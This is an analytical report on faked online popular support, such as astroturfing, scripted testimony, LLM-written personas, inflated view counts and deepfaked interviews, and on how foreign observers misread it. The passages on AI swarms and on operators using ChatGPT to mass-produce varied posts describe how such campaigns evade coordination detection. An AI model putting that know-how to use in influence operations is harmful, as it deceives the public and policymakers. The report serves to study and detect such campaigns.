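# Faked popular support online and how outside observers should weigh it

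## Outside observers, online opinion and the motive to fake it

Faked popular support online consists of posts, accounts, likes or videos that make a person or cause look more widely backed than it is. Political operators faked support long before the internet, with paid crowds and letters written to order. Social media made this cheaper and exposed it to a new audience of outside observers, who judge a country's public opinion from abroad and may act on that judgement. Foreign ministries, aid donors, election missions and political risk firms all employ such observers. Few of them can poll the country they study, so many use online activity there as a proxy for public opinion.

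Faked support can pass from a campaign through a platform, monitoring software, an analyst and a report to a decision-maker without anyone after the campaign lying. In an invented example, thirty people run 3,000 accounts, and over a weekend each account posts twenty times in praise of an opposition leader. The platform displays the 60,000 posts, adds likes and a place on the trending list, and doesn't show that only thirty people are behind them. An analyst in a foreign capital uses social listening software, which collects and summarises large amounts of social media activity to learn what people think. The software combines the 60,000 posts with 20,000 from ordinary users, half of which favour the leader, and rates 88 per cent of the total as favourable. Without the campaign, the figure would have been 50 per cent. The analyst writes that online sentiment runs strongly the leader's way.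 An editor, cutting a report on five countries to two pages, shortens this to "the leader enjoys broad popular support", and a minister reads that line when deciding whether to receive the leader.

The thirty people were astroturfing, which means presenting an organised campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. Platforms police an overlapping offence, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Organised real support can look much the same online, as when party members post from a shared script under their own names without pretending to be anyone else. An observer who dismisses them as bots has made a false positive, marking a real person or movement as fake, and that mistake can lead people abroad to ignore a genuine opposition.

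### Persuasion and evidence

Some campaigns aim to persuade local people, on the theory that a voter who sees a crowd may join it. Others aim at a foreign public, hoping that readers in London or Washington will press their own governments. This section covers a third aim, supplying evidence about local people to someone who will act on it. The same posts can serve all three purposes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, cites research finding that the Ethiopian government and its supporters used Twitter during the civil war of 2020 to 2022 both to rally support for the war at home and to resist pressure from abroad.

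Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation, ran a Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign may not have failed on its own terms, but it was weak as persuasion. A campaign to fake evidence of public opinion depends less on readers, because a post that no citizen sees still adds one to an analyst's count.

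The rewards for faking online support are large relative to the effort. Recognition, grants, a seat at peace talks or relief from sanctions may depend on the judgement of a few distant officials, and distorting the online evidence they use is easier than winning over a population. Faking support also weakens that evidence. An observation's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A hashtag with 60,000 posts would be good evidence of popularity in a country where only real enthusiasm could produce it. Where a small team can produce it as easily for an unpopular leader as for a popular one, the ratio falls towards one and the hashtag provides almost no evidence of popularity.

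### Who reads online opinion, and how well this is documented

The clearest evidence of outside observers tracking online opinion comes from foreign ministries. In the early 2010s, US State Department staff wrote short daily briefings on the online response to particular events, such as the closure of the US embassy in Syria, in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. Brookings' *Ediplomacy* described these briefings as anecdotal. Social media appealed partly because it was fast. CNA (2012), a US research organisation, reported one official's estimate that intelligence reporting ran hours to days behind the news media, which ran hours behind social media.

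By the end of 2024 the State Department had automated much of the middle of the chain. Its *AI Inventory* (2024) lists a tool that groups social media posts by theme and another, SentiBERTIQ, that assigns a sentiment to each text and produces a spreadsheet of results with confidence intervals. SentiBERTIQ's developers trained it on 2.2 million labelled tweets in English, Spanish, Arabic and both written forms of Chinese. The list also includes a tool for finding near-identical texts and a detector for synthetic faces, so the staff had considered fakery. The inventory does not show how much weight anyone gave the tools' output.

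Other tools condense the news. Northstar, which the department launched in 2024, translates and summarises a million articles a day from some 200 countries in over 100 languages, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the department was also using AI to scour social media for its public diplomacy staff abroad. Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, on top of media summaries and other reports from 270 posts, according to the US government's Technology Modernization Fund, which helps explain the pressure to condense. Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat, wrote in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) that diplomats now use AI every day to analyse media narratives and prepare briefings.

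Britain's Foreign Office does similar work. Pulsar's *Social Intelligence meets Modern Diplomacy* (2026), a software vendor's notice for a webinar with a Foreign Office manager, mentions "public opinion tracking" and central teams in London that brief ministers. A vendor has reason to make its product sound important, but the speaker came from the ministry. The Swedish Institute, a public agency, does something narrower. In a piece for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, it described how it follows discussion of Sweden abroad, with alerts when volumes rise. That is a sensible use of the data, since the institute wants to know what is said about Sweden online. *Interpreting Public Sentiment in Diplomacy Events* (2025) goes further, setting out a model trained on descriptions of diplomatic events and the public discussion around them. The model predicts the reaction to an event, then tests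 how changes to the event's description would alter that reaction. Its developers call the output a "public sentiment proxy".

This evidence shows online opinion being collected and summarized. The public record rarely shows a decision that depended on a reading of that opinion, and it would be wrong to assume that ministers act on sentiment scores alone.

Journalists are the group that researchers have studied best, and they matter to diplomats, who often learn of events from the press. For *Social Media as Public Opinion*, Shannon McGregor analysed news stories about the 2016 US election and interviewed reporters. She found that the press presented online sentiment and trends as a form of public opinion, alongside polls and street quotes, although social media users did not reflect the electorate. McGregor (2019) explained in *Watching the Democratic debate tonight with Twitter on the little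 screen* that journalists turned to Twitter partly because they had lost faith in polls. In *From the Streets to the Tweets*, Beckers and Strikovic (2026) gave 143 Flemish political journalists different kinds of information about public opinion. The journalists rated polls as more representative than Twitter, yet a selection of citizens' tweets moved their own estimates of opinion the most, especially on soft news. If that carries over to analysts, a few vivid posts in a briefing may sway them more than the caveat printed beside the posts.

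Evidence for the other groups is thin. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, suggested that the US aid agency USAID could use the State Department's media tools to gauge public sentiment on its projects, but this was only a proposal. Election missions monitor online campaigning under official guidelines, but there are few documented cases of a mission treating the volume of online activity as a measure of what voters want. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues name election monitors, journalists and policymakers among those who risk mistaking online consensus for national opinion, but they base this on argument. Commercial risk analysts publish little about their methods. The State Department uses open-source political, social and economic data to forecast conflict and mass mobilisation, and its inventory does not mention social media for this work.

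### Why the proxy is weak with no fakes at all

Many people are not online. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that the Afrobarometer survey covered in 2024 and 2025. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, who bring these figures together, note that access rises with income, education and city life. Suppose an observer learned, with perfect accuracy, that 80 per cent of internet users in a country with 36 per cent access backed a leader. Those supporters would make up 29 per cent of the population. The views of the 64 per cent who are offline would be unknown, so national support could lie anywhere from 29 to 93 per cent. Diaspora accounts add to the uncertainty because their owners, though real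 people with real views, may not live or vote in the country. In Mali, these accounts contributed a substantial share of the Twitter posts that researchers examined.

A minority of people online write most of what is posted. For *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, Pew Research Center surveyed 2,548 American adults who used Twitter and examined the posts of those who shared their account names. The most active quarter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets over three months in 2021, according to figures quoted by infoDOCKET (2021). Engagement is also concentrated among a few users. *The illusion of online public opinion in Lebanon's political conflicts* (Soufan, 2026) reported that the top 1 per cent of users accounted for more than 60 per cent of engagement in online discussion of Lebanon. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a research review by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, found the same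 gap between the few who post and the many who only read across periods, platforms and cultures.

Readers are bad at judging how many people are behind what they see online. Americans believe that 43 per cent of Reddit users post severely toxic comments and that 47 per cent of Facebook users share false news, when the true figures lie between 3 and 8.5 per cent, according to studies described in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* (Hedrih, 2026). The studies concern bad behaviour, not political support, but observers judging political support also risk mistaking a lot of content for a lot of people.

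Fear silences one side more than the other. In a Malian survey, about 68 per cent of journalists and media workers reported worrying about censorship or censoring themselves, especially on security and justice. The survey didn't cover the general public, but it suggests that cautious citizens might censor themselves too. States also cut online access during elections and conflicts. In Egypt, opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted their posts calling for protest. These precautions are sensible, but they make genuine dissidents look somewhat like fake accounts, so observers can mistake real opposition for fakery.

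Platforms then favour posts that draw engagement, and these may not represent the views of most users, as Iyer (2025) noted in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, an account of the Oswald review. Oswald and colleagues warn that the distortion can spread to people who never use the platforms, and even to the positions legislators take. The straw polls that users run on social media look more like measurement but have the same faults. Anyone can post one, and *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) raises the possibility that bots, foreign accounts and hyperactive users vote in them.

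### The record against polls and votes

Researchers have been comparing social media estimates with real results since about 2010. The broadest tally, *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020), pooled 74 published studies and found that the estimates were on average less accurate than the established benchmarks. Across 157 estimates of vote share, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimate and outcome, was 4.8 percentage points. In a two-candidate race, an error of that size on one candidate's share changes the margin between the two by nearly ten points.

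The average error varied by method. It was 6.4 points for counting positive and negative words, 3.6 for machine-learned sentiment, and 2.1 for machine-learned sentiment combined with structural data, such as the links between accounts, though the last figure comes from only 20 estimates. Errors were similar in full democracies (4.9), flawed democracies (4.1) and hybrid regimes (4.6), which mix elections with authoritarian control. For authoritarian regimes, the published tables give no average error, only a measure of correlation from 30 estimates. Outside observers most need a track record where polls are scarce and votes are unreliable, but it is hard to build one there. An earlier review by Daniel Gayo-Avello, *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), had the same problem with a test in Singapore. The test's error was 5.2 points, but there were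 no polls to compare it with, because Singapore bans them before elections.

Individual studies show how unstable the results can be. For the 2016 US election, *Election Bias* (2017) estimated from Twitter that Donald Trump would take 52.4 per cent of the two-party popular vote. He took 49.0 per cent, so the estimate was 3.4 points too high and put the wrong candidate ahead, while polls underestimated his share by 2.0 points. An early study had found that Twitter sentiment about Barack Obama tracked his Gallup approval rating. When other researchers repeated the method on slightly different dates, the correlation was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They raised it to 0.64 by first training software to pick out political tweets, but *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of such studies, found it unclear whether even that was more accurate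 than reusing Gallup's previous figures. The review also records a success in Portugal, where tweets gave a better estimate of opinion on five politicians than earlier polls did.

The best recent result, from *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), is stronger than any of these. The study polled X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign without asking them anything. It drew accounts from both political searches and unrelated trending topics, to include people who seldom discuss politics. A large language model discarded accounts that did not belong to real people in the target population, then inferred each remaining user's age, sex, past vote and current preference from their profile and posts. Cerina then weighted the results to match the population. The last poll, with 1,054 users, picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC) and had less state-level bias than most established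 pollsters. Some of those contests were easy to predict, since 45 of the 51 voted for the same party as in 2020 and the model was given the 2020 results. Even so, the result is impressive and shows that social media contains usable information about opinion.

Cerina's method worked because he counted people instead of posts, knew the make-up of the population and had past results to draw on. For the same reasons, it does little for a trending hashtag. Many of the countries that outside observers watch have no trustworthy census or honest election to supply the weights. The method also relies on a model to identify accounts with no person behind them.

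### What generative AI changes

Writing thousands of messages takes labour, so operators of older campaigns copied and pasted, and observers could use software to group the copies. Generative AI removes much of that labour. In experiments that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues review, small models running on ordinary computers produced short political messages in the voice of an assigned character with less time and money. The experiments do not establish the cost of a whole campaign, which includes accounts, management and local knowledge.

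The largest claims are about AI swarms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Each agent would be a synthetic persona, an invented person whose face, voice or posts are produced by AI. One operator could run thousands. The personas could map a community, learn its slang, test which messages catch on and stay active around the clock for as long as the operator pays. Earlier detection methods looked for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent, and such accounts are harder to spot when their wording varies and they post at irregular times.

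Schroeder, Cha and colleagues see the main harm as "synthetic consensus". Pooled judgements are informative when people reach them independently, and posts controlled by one source are not independent, however different they sound. The effective number of voices is the number of independent opinions that a set of posts is worth after allowing for shared origin. In the invented campaign above, thirty people produced 60,000 posts, and if all thirty were following one client's instructions, the effective number may be one. AI does not change that number, but it makes the number much harder to work out.

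Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, whose paper has the same lead researcher as the swarms paper, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation. At the lowest, human operators use AI to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct coordinated synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the highest, which the team treats as speculative, swarms revise their own objectives. The documented cases are at the lower levels. Hanhijärvi (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, chiefly to produce content that is cheaper, larger in scale and more personalised. In one state-backed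 campaign, the adoption of AI coincided with a rise in the number of articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

The empty upper rungs should not reassure observers much, because a campaign needs only many messages that do not look like copies to shift a count of favourable posts, and the lowest rung already supplies those. The swarm papers are more useful as a warning about persuasion and infiltration, where adaptation and long memory would matter more.

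Language offers limited protection against faked support. AI models have less data for many African languages than for English and perform worse in them, so a synthetic persona may make mistakes that a local reader would catch. But the shortage of data also weakens the software that looks for coordination in those languages and makes it more likely to flag real speakers. Campaigns can hire local people to fix the text, or write in a regional or colonial language instead.

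Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think campaigns will most likely hire people. They expect mixed operations to arrive before autonomous ones, with AI drafting and translating posts while influencers, activists, diaspora commentators or ordinary citizens choose which to use, change a few words and post them under their own names. Such a campaign falls between astroturfing and organised real support, because the accounts are real and the people may be sincere, but the words came from a central office. Its effective number of voices is somewhere between one and the number of people taking part, and observers cannot tell where from the posts alone.

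## Forms of manufactured support and the cases on record

A display of support aimed at foreign observers is weaker evidence of local opinion than one aimed at local voters and needs more checking, so it helps to identify the intended audience early.

### Working out the intended audience

Four features of a campaign help: its language, the people it tags, its timing and the platforms it uses.

Language is the quickest sign to check. People who want to persuade their neighbours normally write in a language their neighbours read. A burst of English posts about a country where few people know English suggests that the posts are meant for foreign readers, and so do English subtitles under local speech. This evidence is weaker in countries such as Kenya and India, where many people discuss politics in English, and weaker still when a large diaspora takes part.

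Tags are more direct, because someone who tags a foreign minister, an embassy or a UN agency wants that office to see the post. Real activists often do this, and with good reason.

Timing can be evidence of faked support when activity starts within days of a foreign accusation, a sanctions vote or a decision on recognition. Local people react to foreign news too, so this evidence is strongest when the local press barely covered the event.

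A debate has few local readers if it is on a platform that the government blocks or that few local people use. Usage figures need to cover the same months as the posts, because usage can change quickly in a crisis.

An observer can use features such as English text and tagged ambassadors to learn who was meant to read the posts, but not whether the support is real. A persecuted minority that is ignored at home also has good reason to use both. Organisers often address voters and foreigners at once.

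### Scripted testimony from Xinjiang

In 2021 thousands of short videos appeared online in which residents of Xinjiang said they were happy and "very free". Xinjiang is the western Chinese region where the Communist Party has repressed Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. Most of the clips carried no logo or other official mark. ProPublica's *How China Spreads Its Propaganda Version of Life for Uighurs*, a 2021 investigation with The New York Times, analysed more than 3,000 of the videos and found evidence that the Chinese government had organised the campaign.

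Comparing the videos reveals the script. More than 2,000 of them attacked Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state. In over 1,000, the speaker claimed to have recently come across his remarks. More than 600 speakers used an expression meaning "complete nonsense" or something close to it, and more than 280 used the same four-character phrase for "born and raised". A used-car dealer who appeared in one clip told reporters by phone that the local propaganda authorities had produced it.

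The videos were fairly clearly meant for viewers outside China. On 19 January 2021 the State Department declared that China was committing genocide in Xinjiang. Within days, videos criticising Pompeo appeared on Pomegranate Cloud, an app owned by the regional arm of the party newspaper. Someone then added English subtitles and put the clips on YouTube and Twitter, both of which China blocks. More than 300 Twitter accounts, nearly all with fewer than five followers, spread them. Later videos in the same style, spread by the same route, attacked H&M and other clothing brands that had raised concerns about forced labour in cotton. Since the clips began on a Chinese app, they may also have had a domestic use, such as letting local officials show loyalty.

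About thirty accounts on Twitter and YouTube did little but store and repost the clips, and those on YouTube drew more than 480,000 views. Two representatives of China's foreign ministry posted one of the videos. Pompeo told the reporters that friends, and occasionally his son, had come across the testimonials and sent them to him. He thought repetition could work in places without much other media. The reporters found no official whose mind the videos had changed.

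The videos have a likelihood ratio close to one, because residents who disagreed could not safely have filmed a reply, and testimonials of contentment would have appeared whether or not people were content. Visiting diplomats could not easily check, because on government tours they could speak to locals only while officials watched. Rebiya Kadeer, a Uighur activist in exile, recognised two granddaughters in one clip and said that they had to say what the government wanted. Tests for fake people would not have flagged the speakers, who were real. The lead data reporters later described their methods at a journalism conference, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported the team's warning that other authoritarian governments might adopt scripted or coerced testimony from "ordinary people".

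### Personas written with language models

Filming thousands of shopkeepers and farmhands takes a state with officials in every town. Language models can produce ordinary-sounding messages more cheaply, and supporters of Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, were early users. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024), by Wack, Linvill and Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, described a network of at least 464 accounts on X that had posted over 650,000 messages since January 2024. That is about 1,400 messages per account, or roughly eight a day, and many real enthusiasts post that much. According to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT and similar tools to mass-produce messages that faked support for the government and attacked its critics.

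Accounts differ on who sponsored the campaign. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, wrote that Kagame's government had launched it, while Africa Confidential referred to the government's backers. A diplomat planning to raise the matter in Kigali would need to know which account was right.

It is also unclear whom the network was trying to reach. At the end of May 2024 a group of media outlets published "Rwanda Classified", reports on the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali and on the government's efforts to silence critics. A Clemson researcher recounted on allAfrica that the network then flooded online discussion of the reports with pro-Kagame content. That timing suggests the posts were aimed at foreign readers, but they could also have been aimed at Rwandan voters, since the country was due to vote on 15 July. *Rwanda's AI-Driven Social Media Campaign Uncovered*, a Gambian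 news report, lists the audience as the surrounding region, Europe and Rwandans themselves. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, describes the attacks on the journalists as an attempt to reach people outside the country.

Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* records that one February, after Clemson had exposed the network, one of its accounts tagged Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, and called for his resignation. Three of the four pictures in the post came from Grok, the AI system built into X. Other accounts posted one of those pictures at least five times in four days, targeting Ramaphosa each time. Nobody has shown what effect these posts had.

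OpenAI has better evidence of intent than outside researchers, because it can read what operators ask its models to do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Operators in one group wrote in simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills, and probably fake accounts posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company that has provincial governments as clients.

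In the other group, one user called the accounts they controlled a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform on someone's behalf. This group asked for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and, for Taiwanese readers, traditional Chinese. The subjects included US tariffs and technological dominance.

Both campaigns were mainly attempts at persuasion, and the one about data centres addressed the American public. A foreign embassy in Washington that sampled X for American opinion on data centres would still have collected the campaign's comments. Few people responded to either campaign, and OpenAI found no sign that real users with large followings had picked them up. OpenAI has a stake in the subject because it depends on data centres and because a connected network had spread false claims that its users' data had leaked. Many real Americans worry about electricity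 prices, and attributing their complaints to Chinese operators would be a false positive.

In 2026, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub also reported on a multilingual operation affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard on X, Instagram and Bluesky, the return of a Chinese network called Green Cicada, and Russian narratives aimed at voters in Hungary's parliamentary election. The Iranian operation's use of several languages suggests that it was meant for foreign readers.

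### Organisations that exist mostly on paper

Officials find it easier to ignore an anonymous account than an organisation with a name, a website and a seat at a meeting. One operation exploited this in Brussels and Geneva for at least fifteen years from 2005. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020) exposed it for EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, and called it "Indian Chronicles". They attributed it to the Srivastava Group, an Indian business group, and found that the Indian news agency ANI amplified its output. The operation aimed to discredit Pakistan and, to a lesser extent, China, and to win support for India from the EU and the UN.

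The operators' most original technique was to revive dead organisations. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with UN accreditation can speak at sessions of the Human Rights Council, but new accreditation is hard to get. The investigators linked at least ten accredited NGOs to the operation, most of them real organisations that had ceased to exist. One, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, had been inactive since the late 1970s and was revived in 2005. Its former chairman, the law professor Louis Sohn, seemed to attend a council meeting in 2007, although he had died in 2006. The operators also revived a defunct canned food industry body as an organisation that sent students in Geneva to speak to the UN about Pakistan.

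The operators added more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries and registered over 550 web domains. In Brussels, they helped set up three informal groups in the European Parliament and organised trips for its members. Some trips passed for official EU delegations, though the Parliament had not sent anyone. In less than six months, one fake outlet, EU Chronicle, collected articles that eleven members had written or endorsed. ANI then reported the articles as the work of an independent European publication.

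Much of the activity was plainly aimed at outsiders, since it took place inside their institutions. But Machado and colleagues concluded that the resulting media content mainly targeted Indians. The operation made it look in Geneva as if a range of civil society groups shared concerns about Pakistan, and in India as if European institutions backed the Indian position.

The investigators say the effects included demonstrations, posters, events inside the Parliament, the members' trips and Pakistan's summoning of the Swiss ambassador. They also list influence on European and international policy, which is harder to demonstrate than the rest. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the Parliament, and two organisations contested parts of the findings. EU DisinfoLab corrected some details, stood by the rest, and noted that the BBC and Politico, among others, had corroborated its work. It also warned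 against using the findings to discredit minority movements in Pakistan, which had real grievances before others exploited them.

Generative AI has since made it quicker to build a convincing institution. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website has research papers, many of them apparently copied, and an index of national sovereignty that praises Russia. It lists experts who never agreed to take part, including at least three current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Brandt works. The site also claims UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. OpenAI found that operators in Russia had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute, mostly in English, and had tried to hide signs that they were Russian.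 The institute published a heated statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial.

The institute invented expert opinion rather than popular opinion. It can still mislead an analyst who doubts an online trend and looks for a second source, if the same operators are behind both the trend and the institute.

### Rival campaigns over Tigray

In November 2020 war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the ruling party of the northern region of Tigray. The government shut down telephones and the internet there on the first day. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021) follows the two campaigns that then competed for foreign attention on Twitter. It draws on interviews with the organisers as well as tweets, so their motives are better documented than in most cases.

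On the Tigrayan side, Lwam Gidey, a student in the US who could not reach her family, launched the website Stand With Tigray with her sister two days after the war began. It offered tweets for supporters to copy and post, with hashtags and the names of officials to tag. Thousands of Tigrayans joined Twitter, many for the first time, and within about a week new accounts produced roughly a quarter of all English tweets about the conflict. Government supporters copied the technique, and some formed a coalition, the Global Ethiopia Advocacy Nexus, after a December 2020 meeting for American policymakers and think tanks. Its purpose was to coordinate messages and recruit accounts with many followers. Ethiopian officials and embassies used the same hashtags.

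All four features suggest that the campaigns on both sides were aimed at outsiders. They wrote in English, tagged US and other policymakers, began with a war that foreign governments were deciding how to handle, and used Twitter, which beforehand accounted for about 7 per cent of Ethiopian traffic, far behind Facebook. By March 2021 Twitter's share had risen to 44 per cent, according to *Ethiopian diaspora groups organize click-to-tweet Tigray campaigns* (2021) by DFRLab, an American research group. The organisers also described their audience as outsiders, and many of them were part of the diaspora.

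Yet most of the support was real. Investigators found no automation in either campaign. Twitter treated mass copying as platform manipulation and suspended some accounts for it, but the people posting were mostly anxious relatives and committed partisans. Both campaigns included some invented people, who had more influence on the pro-government side. "George Bolton UN", supposedly a former UN official, praised the Ethiopian government, and state-affiliated media repeated his remarks before Twitter suspended the account. According to Almendron's *In Ethiopia's digital battle over the Tigray region, facts are casualties*, researchers who analysed over 500,000 tweets found that disinformation made up a surprisingly small share, despite the many accusations of lying during the war.

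Dismissing the copied tweets would have been a serious error. In late February 2021 Amnesty International reported that Eritrean soldiers had massacred civilians in the city of Axum, and people tweeted #AxumMassacre nearly 140,000 times in a day. Government supporters called the report fake, but Ethiopia's own human rights commission later concluded that Eritrean soldiers had killed more than a hundred civilians there. Still, nobody could infer the number of supporters from the tweet count, because one person could post many copies, much of the activity came from abroad, and the blackout had cut off people in Tigray. The tweets were decent evidence that many Tigrayans abroad cared intensely, but poor evidence of what Ethiopians as a whole thought.

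### Inflated numbers

The simplest way to fake support is to inflate the numbers shown on posts without involving real people. Matryoshka, a Russian operation also known as Operation Overload, has done this in the United States. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, named it after the nesting dolls because its accounts hide behind one another. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported on at least eight posts that appeared on X on 11 and 12 September 2026, each with two videos. In the videos, which carried a CNN logo, well-known Americans appeared to explain why they would not vote for Democrats in November.

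A month later, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts. The available figures are second-hand, from The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage. According to Antibot4Navalny, posts jumped to 200,000 views in the first hour and then levelled off. Mother Jones estimated that such a post probably reached only a few thousand people on X. If 4,000 people saw a post that displayed 200,000 views, the displayed count was fifty times the actual audience.

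The language, timing and platform suggest that the operators wanted to reach American voters, who might think a clip with a high view count was worth watching. Whoever pays for an operation like this may also judge it by its view counts, and would then be as easy to fool as any foreign analyst. No source establishes that the operators inflated the counts for that reason.

Matryoshka's engagement numbers have often been unconvincing. A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that tracks extremism and influence operations, found TikTok videos from the operation with ten times more likes than views, according to Odessa Journal. On Bluesky, its posts averaged less than one like each. Its operators keep trying, however, and *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) follows them into the campaigns for Germany's 2026 regional elections.

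Anyone can buy such numbers. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, regularly pays commercial sellers for fake engagement to see how platforms respond. In one recent test across seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, their best average so far, though some did much worse than others. The centre found that manipulation was still cheap and easy to buy, so a high count gives little reason to assume a powerful sponsor.

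### Synthetic faces and street interviews

Video used to be harder to fake than text, and observers tended to trust it more. Campaigns in 2025 and 2026 have used AI-made people to exploit that trust. The Burke Institute's promoters used invented personas who spoke directly to the camera. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes a network of 128 TikTok accounts that investigators found before the country's 2025 parliamentary election. All the videos on one account, "Ana Nicolaeva", were AI-generated. Another account in the network, apparently automated, wrote 140 comments in a few weeks, including 37 under Nicolaeva's videos and 32 under those of a second account that posted AI videos. The timing suggests that this material was aimed at voters rather than at the foreign election observers who would also have seen it.

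Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, appears in hundreds of fake clips, according to *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. In these clips, pop stars and Donald Trump endorse him, and he draws crowds larger than the Pope's. Their audience is unclear. Traoré has admirers across the continent, and some of the clips may come from fans or from people earning money from views, without instruction from his government. A foreign analyst who measured his popularity by this material would mix Burkinabe opinion with that of people who have never lived under him.

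Faked street interviews imitate public opinion more closely, because journalists use real ones to show what ordinary people think. In June 2025, Philippine news outlets reported that Senator Ronald dela Rosa had shared a Filipino-language clip in which AI-generated schoolboys, stopped in the street, objected to the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte. Dela Rosa praised the boys' understanding of events and, when critics pointed out that they did not exist, defended sharing the clip because he agreed with its message. He was already an ally of Duterte, so the clip did not change his position, but it gave him a supposed sample of young opinion to show to others.

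### Whether officials are moved

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran the best-known experiment on AI-written letters to legislators. They wrote letters on six issues and used them to prompt GPT-3, then the leading language model, to produce hundreds more from the left and the right. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by the model, to roughly 7,200 US state legislators and compared the reply rates. On three issues, the rates were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, the AI-written letters got fewer replies, but the difference was only about two percentage points on average.

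The experiment showed that legislators' offices answered GPT-3's letters from invented constituents almost as readily as human-written letters. A reply does not mean that a legislator changed a vote, and each legislator received only about five letters, so the experiment did not test the effect of a flood of mail. The result is now mainly of historical interest because current models write far better than GPT-3, which makes prose quality even less useful for detecting fake letters. Foreign ministries are probably in a weaker position than those legislators, who could at least check whether a correspondent lived in the district.

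Evidence from real campaigns is patchier. Eleven members of the European Parliament put their names to articles for EU Chronicle, which is a kind of influence, though some may already have held those views. In the Tigray case, most of the policymakers the two campaigns tagged did not engage, and the Casebook's researchers could not determine how much the tweets influenced international debate. Ethiopia Insight (2022) reported that diplomats gave more credence to federal officials in the first phase of the war. By mid-2021 the pro-government coalition was moving from Twitter towards hired lobbyists and research for US policymakers, perhaps because its organisers had concluded that the tweets had little effect.

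Exposing a campaign does not show that it worked. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and recalls that some ominous-sounding foreign campaigns turned out to have reached almost no one. Oremus and Jiménez described a study of 135 Matryoshka posts, 134 of which drew likes and shares mostly from bots. The other, a fake news video about the US aid agency USAID, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. Published cases are also a skewed sample, since investigators cannot describe campaigns they fail to catch.

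Posts that nobody reads can still mislead foreign analysts, because their software counts them too. OpenAI placed the Chinese campaigns it identified in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread between platforms and to real audiences. The scale is a sensible measure of persuasion, but it does not show whether the posts distorted a ministry's data. That would require comparing the ministry's samples with the lists of accounts that platforms later removed.

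## Looking for signs of fabrication

Investigators look for signs of fabrication in an account, its posts and any campaign that may connect it to other accounts. Each check can miss what another would find. For example, an invented person can write convincing posts from a week-old account, and thousands of real people can post the same text from accounts they have had for ten years.

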